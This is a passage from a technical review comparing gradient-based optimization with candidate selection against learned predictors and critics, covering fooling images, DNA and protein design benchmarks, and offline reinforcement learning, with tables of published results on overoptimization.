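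Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from the average ImageNet image with a little added noise. They continued until the classifier's confidence reached 99.99%, and the resulting images were again mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognizable and lowered the confidence slightly.

Mutation and selection can therefore produce a high-scoring nonsense image without the input gradient, if their effects accumulate over enough rounds. It is unclear from this experiment which method exploits the classifier more at a given score, because the researchers ran gradient ascent to a target confidence but evolution for a fixed number of generations, and they did not measure how recognizable the images were. The two methods found visibly different images. The evolved patterns often contained some features of the category,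 such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball, or orange and blue for a starfish.

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation applies to both methods. A classifier learns what distinguishes one category from another, so the region of input space it assigns to a category can be far larger than the region that real images of that category occupy. An image deep inside the assigned region gets a confident label even if it looks like nothing in the training data. Averaging several classifiers reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Evolution still reached 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories within 4,000 generations when three different networks scored each image jointly.

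### How training changes what the search finds

One remedy is to train the classifier on the images that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 evolved patterns to ImageNet as an extra category and trained a new classifier. When they ran evolution again, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same remedy failed on MNIST, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

In the ImageNet experiment, the new classifier learned to detect the pattern generator's style, which made that particular search less effective. When the researchers tested it on 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of generator, it put 45 of them in the category for fooling images. The experiment did not test whether gradient ascent on the pixels also became harder.

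Another approach is to train the evaluator so that its score is flatter in directions that don't affect the right answer. This would make gradient ascent on the score much safer but would make little difference to best-of-n. In the earlier linear example, the error was so steep that a gradient step gained only 0.10 units of true score per unit of proxy score. If training reduced the error's gradient to a tenth of its size, the gain would rise to 0.92. For best-of-n, the gain was already 0.999 and would hardly change.

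Adversarial training should have this effect. Developers add correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training set, and the classifier can get them right only by responding less to changes that people cannot see. A larger share of its gradient should then correspond to visible features, so gradient ascent should produce more recognizable images.

Flattening the score indiscriminately reduces accuracy. When Szegedy and colleagues heavily penalized large weights in a linear classifier, the average change needed to fool it grew from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but its error rate on new digits rose from 7.4% to 20%. Their first attempt at adversarial training instead reduced a small network's test error from 1.6% to below 1.2%. However, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that making those examples took too much computation to be practical, and that no model at the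 time resisted adversarial changes while keeping top accuracy on ordinary images.

The problem persists after more than a decade of work on attacks and defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and describes pairs of images that look identical to people but receive different labels.

### Fitting a predictor to past designs

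Engineers and biologists often want to run gradient ascent on a learned evaluator. Suppose a laboratory has measured thousands of proteins or materials and cannot afford to test many more. In offline model-based optimization, researchers train a network on the past measurements, usually by minimizing squared error, and then improve a design with a fixed number of steps of gradient ascent on the input. They do not correct the predictor with new measurements along the way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in their review *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use the term "objective hacking" for designs that exploit the predictor's errors in regions without data.

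DNA consists of discrete letters, so gradient ascent needs an extra step. The usual approach represents each position as four probabilities, one per letter, and adjusts them using the gradient. At the end, choosing the most likely letter at each position gives a real sequence. During the search, the predictor scores blends of letters that no molecule can have, and some of the gain in score may disappear in the conversion.

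Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, studied enhancers, short stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity. They trained one predictor on a full set of measurements and used its output as the true score. They ran gradient ascent on a second predictor, trained on a random half of the data, excluding the most active sequences. The second predictor's score rose throughout, while the first predictor's score rose sharply and then dropped.

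This is overoptimization, but it was milder than the researchers expected. They thought gradient ascent would produce adversarial sequences with poor true scores, and they called its results surprisingly good. The table gives the average true score of each method's 16 best designs when the second predictor's training data excluded the most active 40% of sequences. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1 set by the measured data.

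| Search method | Liver cells | Blood-precursor cells | Nerve-tumour cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| PEX (evolutionary) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AdaLead (evolutionary) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary) | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TACO (policy gradient) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent ranked first for one cell type and last for another. Yang and colleagues also describe a run on yeast DNA, apparently with their own policy-gradient method, TACO. Around the 80th round, the predictor's score jumped, while the true score spiked briefly and then declined. This search never used the input gradient, but it led to much the same kind of error.

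### Checking designs with other predictors

The "true score" in that study came from another neural network, trained partly on the same data. If both networks overrate the same sequences, the shared error looks like real quality in the study's results.

*AutoNovo* (Shor and Venugopalan, 2026) used three predictors of how accessible a stretch of DNA is to regulatory proteins. Each search method had 30 minutes to optimize a sequence against one predictor, and the other two then scored the result. The table shows scores for sequences optimized against the BPNet predictor, averaged over 20 starting sequences, with signs reversed so that higher is better. The three predictors use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

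| Search method | BPNet (optimized) | ChromBPNet | Enformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBeam | 21.9 | 10.1 | 804 |
| Fast SeqProp | 23.3 | 10.2 | 712 |
| Ledidi | 40.9 | 10.0 | 1,055 |
| Improved Fast SeqProp | 61.2 | 9.1 | 1,098 |

The first two rows come close to the comparison at equal proxy scores that Garrabrant proposed. Fast SeqProp uses gradients, while AdaBeam is a beam search that does not. The two methods score similarly on BPNet and on ChromBPNet. AdaBeam is ahead on Enformer, but by much less than the spread between Fast SeqProp's individual results. In this small sample, using gradients made little clear difference to how other predictors scored the sequences.

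The last row shows the effect of much stronger optimization. An AI system wrote this program by repeatedly revising a version of Fast SeqProp and keeping the revisions that worked best. The program scored almost three times as high as AdaBeam on BPNet but slightly lower on ChromBPNet. It also scored higher on Enformer, but the AI system had used Enformer to help decide which revisions to keep. ChromBPNet was not used to develop the program, and its scores provide no evidence that the higher BPNet score reflects better sequences.

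Stronger optimization sometimes improves scores on other predictors too. For sequences optimized against ChromBPNet, Fast SeqProp scored 46.3 and AdaBeam scored 37.7, and both of the other predictors also gave Fast SeqProp's sequences higher scores.

### Testing designs in the laboratory

In *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024) measured the true score directly. They wanted DNA sequences that switch on a gene in one type of human cell but not in two others. They trained a predictor, Malinois, on laboratory measurements of 776,474 sequences. They then used each of three search methods to design 4,000 sequences per cell type, and measured all of them in living cells. They scored a sequence by its activity in the target cells minus its highest activity in the other two types, on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a doubling.

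Fast SeqProp, the only one of the three methods that used gradients, did slightly better than the others. On average, its designs beat those of simulated annealing, which accepts or rejects random changes, by 0.41 units (a ratio of about 1.3) and those of AdaLead by 0.62 units (about 1.5). Across all three methods, 94% of designs were specific to the intended cell type.

The researchers also tried something close to best-of-n with a very large n. They scanned the entire human genome with Malinois and took the 4,000 highest-scoring natural sequences for each cell type. Only 74% of these were specific. The median designed sequence beat the median selected one by 1.70 units in blood-precursor cells, 0.65 in liver cells and 2.28 in nerve-tumour cells. Searching beyond the natural sequences increased the measured score as well as the predicted one.

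These comparisons do not match the methods on predicted score, so part of Fast SeqProp's advantage may come from optimizing further. If Fast SeqProp also exploited the predictor's errors more, the effect was too small to cancel its gains. Malinois remained accurate on the sequences in this experiment, and its predictions had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the measurements. It was trained on a very large dataset to predict the same quantity that the laboratory later measured.

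DNA may also be a favourable case for gradient ascent. A final sequence can differ from its starting point only by whole letters, so it cannot contain the tiny changes that fool image classifiers. Much of a sequence's activity depends on short motifs that particular proteins bind, and a predictor can learn these from many examples. *Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design*, which introduced Fast SeqProp, reports that its high-scoring designs contain motifs already known to have the desired effect.

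### Predictors built to be climbed

Several remedies change how the predictor learns. Conservative methods such as conservative objective models (COMs) discourage it from giving high scores to designs unlike those in the data. Some versions of best-of-n use the same pessimism, but these methods apply it during training, so the gradient is less likely to lead to unfamiliar designs.

Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, argue that squared error is the wrong target, because a search only needs the predictor to rank designs correctly. They trained five kinds of predictor, eight times each, and tested them on good designs excluded from the training data. Across five tasks, the rank correlation between low squared error and the quality of the final designs averaged about −0.10. A measure of how well the predictor picked out the best designs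 did better, but its correlation with final quality was still weak, averaging 0.26.

A perfect ranking would be enough for gradient ascent as well as for best-of-n. If U = h(V) for some smooth function h with a positive slope, then

∇U = h′(V)∇V

so the gradient points in the right direction everywhere and only its length is wrong. A nearly perfect ranking guarantees much less. Small ripples in the score might swap the order of only a few almost equal designs and yet reverse the gradient at many points. Best-of-n would hardly be affected.

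Match-Opt trains the predictor to match gradients. Since the data contain scores and no gradients, it uses pairs of designs x and x′. With Δx = x′ − x and ΔV the difference between their measured scores, it minimizes the average of

(ΔV − Δx · ∫₀¹ ∇U(x + tΔx) dt)²

*Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* explains the motivation for the method. Adding a constant to a predictor's scores does not move its peak, so the predictor does not need to match exact values. The gap between its gradient and the true one limits how badly the search can do. The method needs plenty of data because its gradient estimates become much worse with few designs.

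The loss is close to ordinary squared error. The integral of the gradient along the line from x to x′ is U(x′) − U(x), so the expression in brackets is the difference between the errors at the two designs. If the pairs are independent random draws, the average loss is twice the variance of the error. Ordinary squared error is that variance plus the square of the average error, and the average error has no effect on the gradient. Any advantage of Match-Opt must therefore come from practical details, such as which pairs it uses and how it approximates the integral. Unlike the proxy that Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen trained on true gradients, Match-Opt learns nothing about slopes in directions along which the designs never differ.

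### Staying close to real designs

Instead of changing the predictor, researchers can restrict the search with a generative model trained on existing designs. Kim and colleagues describe the goal with Bayes' rule:

p(design | high score) ∝ p(design) · p(high score | design)

The first factor on the right favours realistic designs, and the second favours designs that the data or the predictor associates with high scores. Some methods train a generator to produce designs for a given score and then request a high one. Others use a predictor to steer or retrain an ordinary generator.

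*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) compares gradients and sampling as ways to get a protein sequence generator to produce stable proteins that fold into a given shape. One method backpropagated a stability predictor's gradient into the generator's weights, with or without a KL penalty. Another, sequential Monte Carlo, left the weights unchanged and instead sampled many partial designs, repeatedly keeping the promising ones. The results were evaluated with a separate stability predictor and a folding predictor.

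| Method | Predicted stable | Predicted to fold correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 36.6% | 90.9% | 34.4% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 68.5% | 93.8% | 63.6% |
| Backpropagation, no KL penalty | 100% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Backpropagation, KL penalty | 86.4% | 91.8% | 78.6% |

Backpropagation gave the best result in the table when the penalty kept the generator near realistic proteins. Without the penalty, it made every protein look stable, but two thirds no longer folded into the required shape, and the overall success rate was no better than before training.

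The same study designed enhancers. Backpropagation without the penalty gave the highest predicted activity, 6.44 compared with 5.61 with the penalty. However, an independent model classified only 82.5% of the unpenalized designs as accessible, compared with 92.5% of the penalized ones. Sequential Monte Carlo reached a predicted activity of 4.15, with 39.9% of its designs classified as accessible. These comparisons don't equalize effort, since backpropagation requires a training run in advance, while the sampling methods do their extra work each time they generate a design.

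### Scores on Design-Bench

Tan and colleagues ran 22 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard set of test problems for offline design. Two tasks involve the body shapes of the walking robots Ant and D'Kitty, one involves superconducting materials, and two involve DNA sequences of 8 and 10 letters. On their scale, 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest true scores in a larger dataset that the methods never see in full, so a design better than any in that dataset scores above 1.

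| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the training data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| REINFORCE (policy gradient) | 0.248 | 0.541 | 0.478 | 0.935 | 0.673 |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary) | 1.712 | 0.725 | 0.463 | 0.944 | 0.641 |
| CbAS (generative) | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.421 | 0.921 | 0.630 |
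| MINs (generative) | 0.906 | 0.939 | 0.464 | 0.910 | 0.633 |
| DDOM (generative) | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.452 | 0.913 | 0.616 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| Match-Opt | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.655 |
| Ranking loss (ListNet) | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.981 | 0.670 |

On both robot tasks, plain gradient ascent produced designs worse than the best one in the data. REINFORCE, which uses only scores and not the input gradient, did even worse on both, so the input gradient alone does not explain these results. CMA-ES, which also uses only scores, did worse than gradient ascent on D'Kitty but far better than every other method on Ant, although its Ant results varied widely between runs. Averaged over the five tasks, CMA-ES ranked 11.4th out of 22, gradient ascent 11.6th and REINFORCE 14th.

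The three generative methods beat the best training design on every task, including the robot tasks where gradient ascent failed. They gained less than gradient ascent on the other three tasks, where it worked well. COMs and Match-Opt recovered almost all of the loss on the robots. The methods in the last three rows still use gradient ascent, so they are the clearest evidence in the table that its results depend on how the evaluator is trained.

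The ranking loss may explain only part of the improvement in the bottom row. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues replaced only the squared error in plain gradient ascent with the same ranking loss. The score on Ant rose from 0.273 to 0.280, far short of the full method's 0.949. The full method also trains on many random lists of 1,000 designs and rescales the predictor's output before the search. Rescaling changes the length of every gradient step, so some of the improvement could come from the search moving a shorter distance.

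Every method submitted 128 final designs, and the table reports the best of them by true score. The protocol does not equalize how often each method queries a predictor before submission. Tan and colleagues' own method takes 100 or 200 gradient steps, while a generator that produces designs for a requested score need not optimize against a predictor at all.

Reporting the best of 128 also favours methods whose designs vary widely, since one excellent design is enough even if the other 127 are bad. A laboratory that could build only one or two of the designs would care more about the typical result. The table also ranks the methods by true score and omits the predicted scores, so it cannot show whether gradient ascent gives a lower true score than sampling at the same predicted score.

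## Reinforcement-learning critics: action gradients against candidate selection

A critic Q(s, a) scores an action in a particular state, whereas a design predictor scores a finished object. The critic's score estimates the total reward that follows when a robot takes that action. In continuous control, an action is a short list of numbers, such as seven joint commands for a robot arm, so the critic has a gradient with respect to the action. Researchers can use that gradient to train an actor, or they can use the critic's scores to choose among candidate actions.

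Most comparisons of action gradients and candidate selection come from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour without trying new actions. If the critic overrates an action missing from the record, the program can't test that action and correct the error.

### Training an actor on the critic's gradient

DDPG trains its actor by reward backpropagation. Offline, researchers usually add an imitation term, known as behavioural cloning or BC, that rewards the actor for resembling the recorded actions. DDPG+BC maximizes the average, over recorded pairs of state s and action a, of

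Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a | s)

where μ(s) is the actor's average action and α sets the strength of imitation. If π is normal with standard deviation 1 in every component, log π(a | s) is −½‖a − μ(s)‖² plus a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to μ(s) to zero gives

μ(s) = ā(s) + ∇ₐQ(s, μ(s)) / α

where ā(s) is the average recorded action in state s. The actor takes the average recorded action and shifts it along the critic's gradient, and the shift grows as α shrinks.

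This imitation term penalizes movement equally in all directions, including those in which the recorded actions never vary. By the covariance formula, the actor's true score therefore increases at the rate of a plain gradient step, not at the rate of sampling.

Many newer actors are flow or diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action over about ten small steps. Passing the gradient back through all the steps is slow and often unstable. Flow Q-learning (FQL) instead trains a second actor that produces an action in one step. It penalizes this actor when its action differs from the one that a flow model trained by imitation produces from the same noise.

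### Letting the critic choose

SfBC, IDQL and related methods train a model only to imitate the recorded actions. At each decision, the model generates N actions, the critic scores them, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n applied to every decision, so the robot is at most N times as likely to take any given action as the imitation model alone would be.

N is usually small, because the robot has to act quickly. With ten generation steps and eight candidates, each decision takes 80 passes through the imitation network. In *FASTER*, Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues (2026) reduce this to ten. They train a second critic to predict an action's value from the initial noise, then turn only the most promising noise into an action. On their robot tasks, this performed about as well as scoring all the finished actions.

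Actions have far fewer components than images, so gradients have a smaller advantage over sampling in raising the score. Suppose the 21 components of a simulated humanoid's action vary independently with standard deviation 1, and Q is linear. A gradient step as long as a typical random step raises the score by 4.6 standard deviations, while best-of-64 raises it by 2.3. For a greyscale image with 10,000 pixels, the gradient step raised the score about thirty times as much as best-of-1,000.

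### How overestimates spread

Gradient training can move an actor towards an action that the critic overrates, even if that action is not in the recorded data. Candidate selection can return an overrated action only if the imitation model proposes it.

An ordinary critic's training can spread such an error, because its target includes its own score for the action that the actor would take in the next state, s′. If the actor has found an overrated action there, the target is too high, and the critic learns to overrate actions that lead to s′. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same process when the target uses the highest-scoring next action. Maximization selects an overestimate, and later updates pass it back to earlier states. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theorem that the critic's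 training loss can grow as the actor moves away from the recorded behaviour.

Selection can also feed this loop. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one version of the method proposes several next actions and uses the best-scoring one in the critic's target. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) observed severe runaway scores in a large maze for a simulated humanoid. Every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can exceed zero. With standard one-step targets, the average Q rose above zero in 14 of 15 training runs and reached magnitudes above 900. The paper's success rates for this maze come from policies that select among candidates, so selection alone apparently did not prevent this.

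Some methods guard directly against errors in the critic. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) approximates the value of good behaviour using only recorded actions, so its training targets never depend on actions absent from the data. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) trains several critics and updates the actor by gradient ascent on the lowest score from a random subset of them. A bad action then scores well only if every critic in the subset overestimates it.

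*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often actors trained with a critic depart from the recorded actions. It defined a region meant to contain 95% of an imitation model's actions. The imitation model's own actions fell outside this region 6.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% for an actor trained to maximize Q with an imitation penalty and 31.3% for an actor trained by weighted imitation. For both critic-trained actors, the critic tended to rate actions outside the region more highly. The weighted-imitation actor left the region most often, although it was trained without the action gradient, by copying recorded actions with weights based on the critic's scores.

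The 6.8% is the share of individual proposals that fall outside the region, before the critic chooses among them. If the critic always preferred actions outside the region, best-of-16 would return one 68% of the time. Lin and colleagues note that a larger N exposes selection to more of the critic's ranking errors.

They also replaced critic-trained actors with a frozen imitation model and used the critic to select among its candidate actions. With an IQL critic, this raised the average success rate on 30 tasks from 47.9% to 68.5%. But the original IQL trains its actor by weighted imitation, not by action gradients, so this result may reveal little about gradients.

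### Three policies from one critic

The largest comparison is by Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They trained each critic first, without an actor, and then extracted policies from it by three methods, so differences between those policies cannot come from the critic. Besides DDPG+BC and selection, they tested advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of weighted imitation that maximizes the average of

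exp(α · A(s, a)) · log π(a | s)

over the recorded pairs. The advantage A(s, a) is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds the estimated value of the state. In AWR a larger α means more reliance on the critic, the opposite of its role in DDPG+BC.

The study covered eight environments and two kinds of critic for each. The researchers varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately and repeated every combination eight times, totaling 15,488 runs. For each combination, they tuned either α or the number of candidates, N. The table shows about half of the results, averaged over all amounts of data. Each task has its own scale. SARSA and CRL critics estimate the value of continuing to act as in the recorded data, while IQL critics are meant to estimate the value of acting well.

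| Task and critic | Weighted imitation | Gradient (DDPG+BC) | Selection (SfBC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| exorl-walker, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| exorl-cheetah, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| gc-antmaze-large, CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| gc-antmaze-large, IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| gc-roboverse, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| antmaze-large, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |

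Gradient extraction scored higher than selection in 13 of the 16 settings, tied in two and scored lower in one. It scored lower on antmaze-large, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. Antmaze-large was also the exception to the general finding that the extraction method often mattered more than how the critic was trained.

Park and colleagues give three reasons why gradients beat weighted imitation. First, weighted imitation can only average recorded actions, so its output stays within their range, while a gradient-trained actor can go somewhat beyond it. On exorl-walker, the gradient-trained actor's actions were visibly more spread out. Second, weighted imitation wastes data. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few actions can dominate training, and the actor overfits them. Third, every weight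 is positive, so the method makes even bad recorded actions more likely. With little data and a flexible network, it can memorize the whole dataset.

Only the first reason clearly applies to selection, which also depends on what the imitation model can propose. Selection uses only the winning candidate instead of averaging them all. In this study, it also chose from only N = 1, 16 or 64 candidates.

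On gc-antmaze-large, a version of the maze task with varying goals, DDPG+BC's performance depended mostly on the amount of policy data when the imitation weight α was large, and mostly on the amount of critic data when α was small. An intermediate value of 1 did well with limited data for either. This would be expected if a weaker imitation term lets the actor use more of what the critic has learned, including its errors.

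### A gradient step at test time

Park and colleagues also tried a much simpler use of the gradient. Their method OPEX trains an actor as usual and freezes it. During each run, the actor proposes an action, and the program adjusts it once before the robot moves:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

The critic stays frozen too, and β sets the length of the step. The step changes only the current action, so its effects don't accumulate in the actor's weights. On eight tasks, OPEX often scored higher than both the original IQL policy and selection.

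OPEX is meant for robots that often reach states missing from the recorded data. Park and colleagues compared offline-trained policies with expert policies on three sets of states: those used in training, held-out recorded states, and states that the policy itself visited. When they let the policies continue learning from new experience, errors on the first two sets often stayed flat while errors on the third fell. A policy may therefore have learned the right actions for familiar states and still choose badly in new ones. OPEX uses the critic again in each new state.

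Selection also uses the critic in new states, so this explanation does not by itself account for OPEX's advantage over selection. The critic may be wrong in those states too. Taking a single step of tuned length limits the effect of such errors, because the action cannot keep following an erroneous gradient as it could over thousands of training updates.

### Gradients with respect to subgoals

A year later, in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers reported the opposite result for a different kind of output. They studied tasks that take many steps, using up to a billion recorded transitions. In their method, SHARSA, a high-level policy trained by imitation proposes N subgoals, each a state to reach a fixed number of steps later. A critic selects one, and a low-level policy picks the robot's actions.

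Performance fell when the researchers replaced this selection with DDPG+BC or FQL, most of all on puzzles in which a robot arm presses buttons to switch lights on and off. A subgoal in these puzzles includes the on or off state of every button. The critic network has a derivative with respect to each button's value, but its training data include no values between on and off, so the slope there need not indicate whether pressing the button would help. Selection avoids this problem because the imitation model mostly proposes button patterns like those in the recorded data.

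This experiment used the largest datasets, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. It also does not contradict the 2024 result, because the researchers still recommend gradients for low-level actions, which are continuous. FQL performed poorly even though it can represent several distinct kinds of subgoal, which suggests that DDPG+BC's simple normal distribution was not the only cause.

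### Selection ahead on robot manipulation

The strongest results for selection come from Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier* (GVC). Their critic works backwards: it estimates how likely an action would be given each possible total reward, then uses Bayes' rule to obtain Q. They normally use it to choose among eight candidates from an imitation flow. For comparison, they used the same design of critic to train a one-step actor by FQL's recipe, minimizing

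α‖μ(s, ε) − Flow(s, ε)‖² − Q(s, μ(s, ε))

where ε is the initial noise and Flow(s, ε) is the imitation flow's action.

On Square, in which a robot arm places a square nut on a peg, selection reached 96% success after 500,000 steps, compared with 78% to 90% for the gradient-trained actors. The best of those actors caught up at a million steps. On Tool Hang, a longer assembly task, selection reached 91%, while the gradient-trained actor stayed near zero for all ten values of α tested, from 0 to 1,000. On puzzle-4x4, learned offline, the gradient-trained actors peaked at around 30% after 400,000 updates and then declined, while selection kept improving to 40%.

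The decline on puzzle-4x4 resembles overoptimization. The failure on Tool Hang is harder to interpret, because an actor that never succeeds may have learned almost nothing from the critic, whether or not the critic was accurate. Swerdlow and colleagues point out that candidates from the imitation flow stay close to the data, while an actor following the gradient may move away from it and make training unstable.

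GVC's critic may also be better suited to ranking than to gradients. It scores an action by adding random noise to it and measuring how well a network can predict that noise. All candidates share the same noise, which cancels much of the randomness when comparing their scores. When the researchers drew separate noise for each candidate and scored each at only one noise level, success on Tool Hang fell from about 80% to 60%. A gradient at a single action can't benefit from this cancellation because it involves no second candidate.

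The paper also reports results for FQL and for selection with more ordinary critics (BFN). Each cell below gives the success rate after offline training, then the rate after another million steps of new experience.

| Task | Gradient-trained actor (FQL) | Selection (BFN) |
|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large | 87% → 100% | 66% → 99% |
| scene | 82% → 100% | 51% → 97% |
| cube-double | 40% → 92% | 79% → 90% |
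| cube-triple | 4% → 83% | 21% → 90% |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 12% → 22% | 32% → 89% |
| puzzle-4x4 | 8% → 38% | 24% → 68% |

New experience nearly closed the gap on the two cube tasks, as expected if trying overrated actions corrects the critic. It widened the gap on the last two tasks, so a lack of such corrections cannot be the whole explanation. FQL was ahead offline on antmaze-large, the one task where gradients did worse than selection in 2024. The two studies used different actors and critics, which evidently can reverse the ranking on similar mazes.

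Training without the action gradient can also make heavy use of a critic. *OGPO* (2026) applies PPO-style updates to a critic's scores while the robot gathers new experience, and describes these updates as the "most aggressive critic exploitation", meaning the fullest use of the critic. Adding best-of-N selection to the trained policy helped only slightly and could increase oscillations when the critic was imperfect.

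### Four extraction methods and three kinds of critic

Abraham and colleagues tested three ways of training a critic, each with four extraction methods: an actor with a normal distribution, selection among an imitation flow's candidates, FQL, and a version of FQL that outputs several consecutive actions at once. Their own critic adds penalties when two estimates along a recorded sequence are inconsistent. For example, the value of acting well from the start should be no lower than the value of following the recorded actions for a while and then acting well. This critic gave the highest average success with every extraction method.

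The study shows how much a given extraction method depends on the critic, although it wasn't designed to rank the methods and used a different training schedule for the normal actor than for the others. In the largest humanoid maze, selection with the standard one-step critic never succeeded on any of the five tasks. Success rates reached at most 38.4% with critics trained on longer stretches of actual reward, and 75.7% with the new critic. Changing the critic can thus matter more than most of the changes of extraction method reported above.

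### Using the gradient while staying near the data

*Generative Value Classifier* mentions adjoint matching as a possible way to narrow the gap between gradients and selection. Li and Levine's *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses it to train flow actors toward the KL-penalized optimum, with the imitation model as the base distribution and Q as the score.

*Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) summarizes the procedure. The current actor generates an action from noise, and the algorithm computes the critic's gradient at the finished action. It reverses the sign and carries the result back through the generation steps, using the derivatives of the fixed imitation flow. This yields a vector λₜ for each intermediate step t. The actor then learns by ordinary regression to move at that step with velocity

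f_β − σₜ²λₜ/2

where f_β is the imitation flow's own velocity and σₜ is the amount of noise at that step.

The algorithm therefore never has to differentiate through the actor while the actor is changing. The imitation flow's derivatives should also weaken the parts of the gradient that lead to actions the flow would rarely produce, much as a latent gradient step does in an image generator. DDPG+BC does not weaken the gradient in this way. At the optimum, an action that the imitation model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its critic score. Rare actions that the critic greatly overestimates remain a danger, as they do under any KL penalty.

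*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) simplifies the method by replacing the backward pass with the critic's gradient multiplied by τ, the fraction of the generation process already completed. It also adjusts the strength of optimization to meet a KL budget. Swerdlow and colleagues did not try adjoint matching with their own critic, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have made the gradient work on Tool Hang.

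Another option is to leave the imitation model unchanged and use the critic's gradient only while the model generates an action. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this with an IQL critic. The simplest takes the critic's gradient at the unfinished, noisy action, but the critic was trained only on finished actions, so its gradient there can be badly wrong. Differentiating through the remaining generation steps avoids this but gives gradients that change sharply with small changes in the noise.

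Their method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), estimates the finished action with one large step,

â = aₜ + (1 − t)·v(s, aₜ, t)

where aₜ is the partly generated action at time t and v is the imitation flow's velocity. It computes ∇Q at â and adds a multiple of it to the velocity. QGF outperformed earlier test-time methods, including best-of-N, on offline tasks with many action components. Here the gradient is ahead of selection again, even though both start from a frozen flow model.

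QGF omits the derivative of â with respect to aₜ, which the chain rule would require, and performed better without it. It also performed better with the rough estimate than with a fully generated action, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to following the exact data distribution less closely. Staying closer to the data therefore isn't always an advantage, even when the critic has learned only from that data.

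### Why the results differ

Data coverage probably explains much of the gradient's success in 2024. Its largest wins came on the exorl tasks, whose ten million transitions come from agents that explored widely without pursuing a goal. Training on such varied actions makes the critic's gradients more reliable. It also means that an imitation model proposes mostly aimless actions, which leaves few good candidates to select from. Conditions on Tool Hang are nearly the reverse, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations by skilled people, which supply good candidates but few examples of what happens after unusual actions.

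The studies also differed in how they generated candidates. In 2024, Park and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution. If half of the recorded actions steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a normal distribution centred between them produces many actions that hit it. The later experiments used flow models, which can learn both routes. Better generators may therefore account for some of selection's improvement since 2024.

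Discreteness matters when the gradient is taken with respect to a discrete variable, such as a button's state in a subgoal. Discrete buttons need not be a problem when the gradient is taken only with respect to the arm's continuous commands. The GVC paper reports average success rates of 99% for FQL and 97% for selection on puzzle-3x3, a smaller version of the puzzle. FQL's lower scores on larger puzzles therefore need another explanation. Perhaps an action's value changes abruptly at the edge between two buttons.

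The right strength α for the imitation term depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100, α must also be 100 times larger to keep the same balance, while selection among N candidates does not change. Park and colleagues searched values from 0 to 1 on the exorl tasks and from 10 to 300 on kitchen. Swerdlow and colleagues found progress only with values in the hundreds or above. A penalty on the critic's scores also has to be tuned. When Lin and colleagues varied the strength of such a penalty on a task with two cubes, the actor stayed closest to the recorded behaviour at 2, but success was highest at 10. Success fell at still greater strengths, perhaps because the penalty had squeezed the scores together until they no longer distinguished good actions from bad.

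Tuning gives the gradient method some protection that it might lack in practice. Park and colleagues chose α for each task and dataset size by running the policies and measuring their real performance. If a weak imitation term let the actor exploit the critic's errors, they could reject that setting for a stronger one. A developer with only a fixed record cannot make this check without risking failures on a real robot. The number of candidates also needs tuning, but the developer can change it without retraining anything.

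### Task return and critic error

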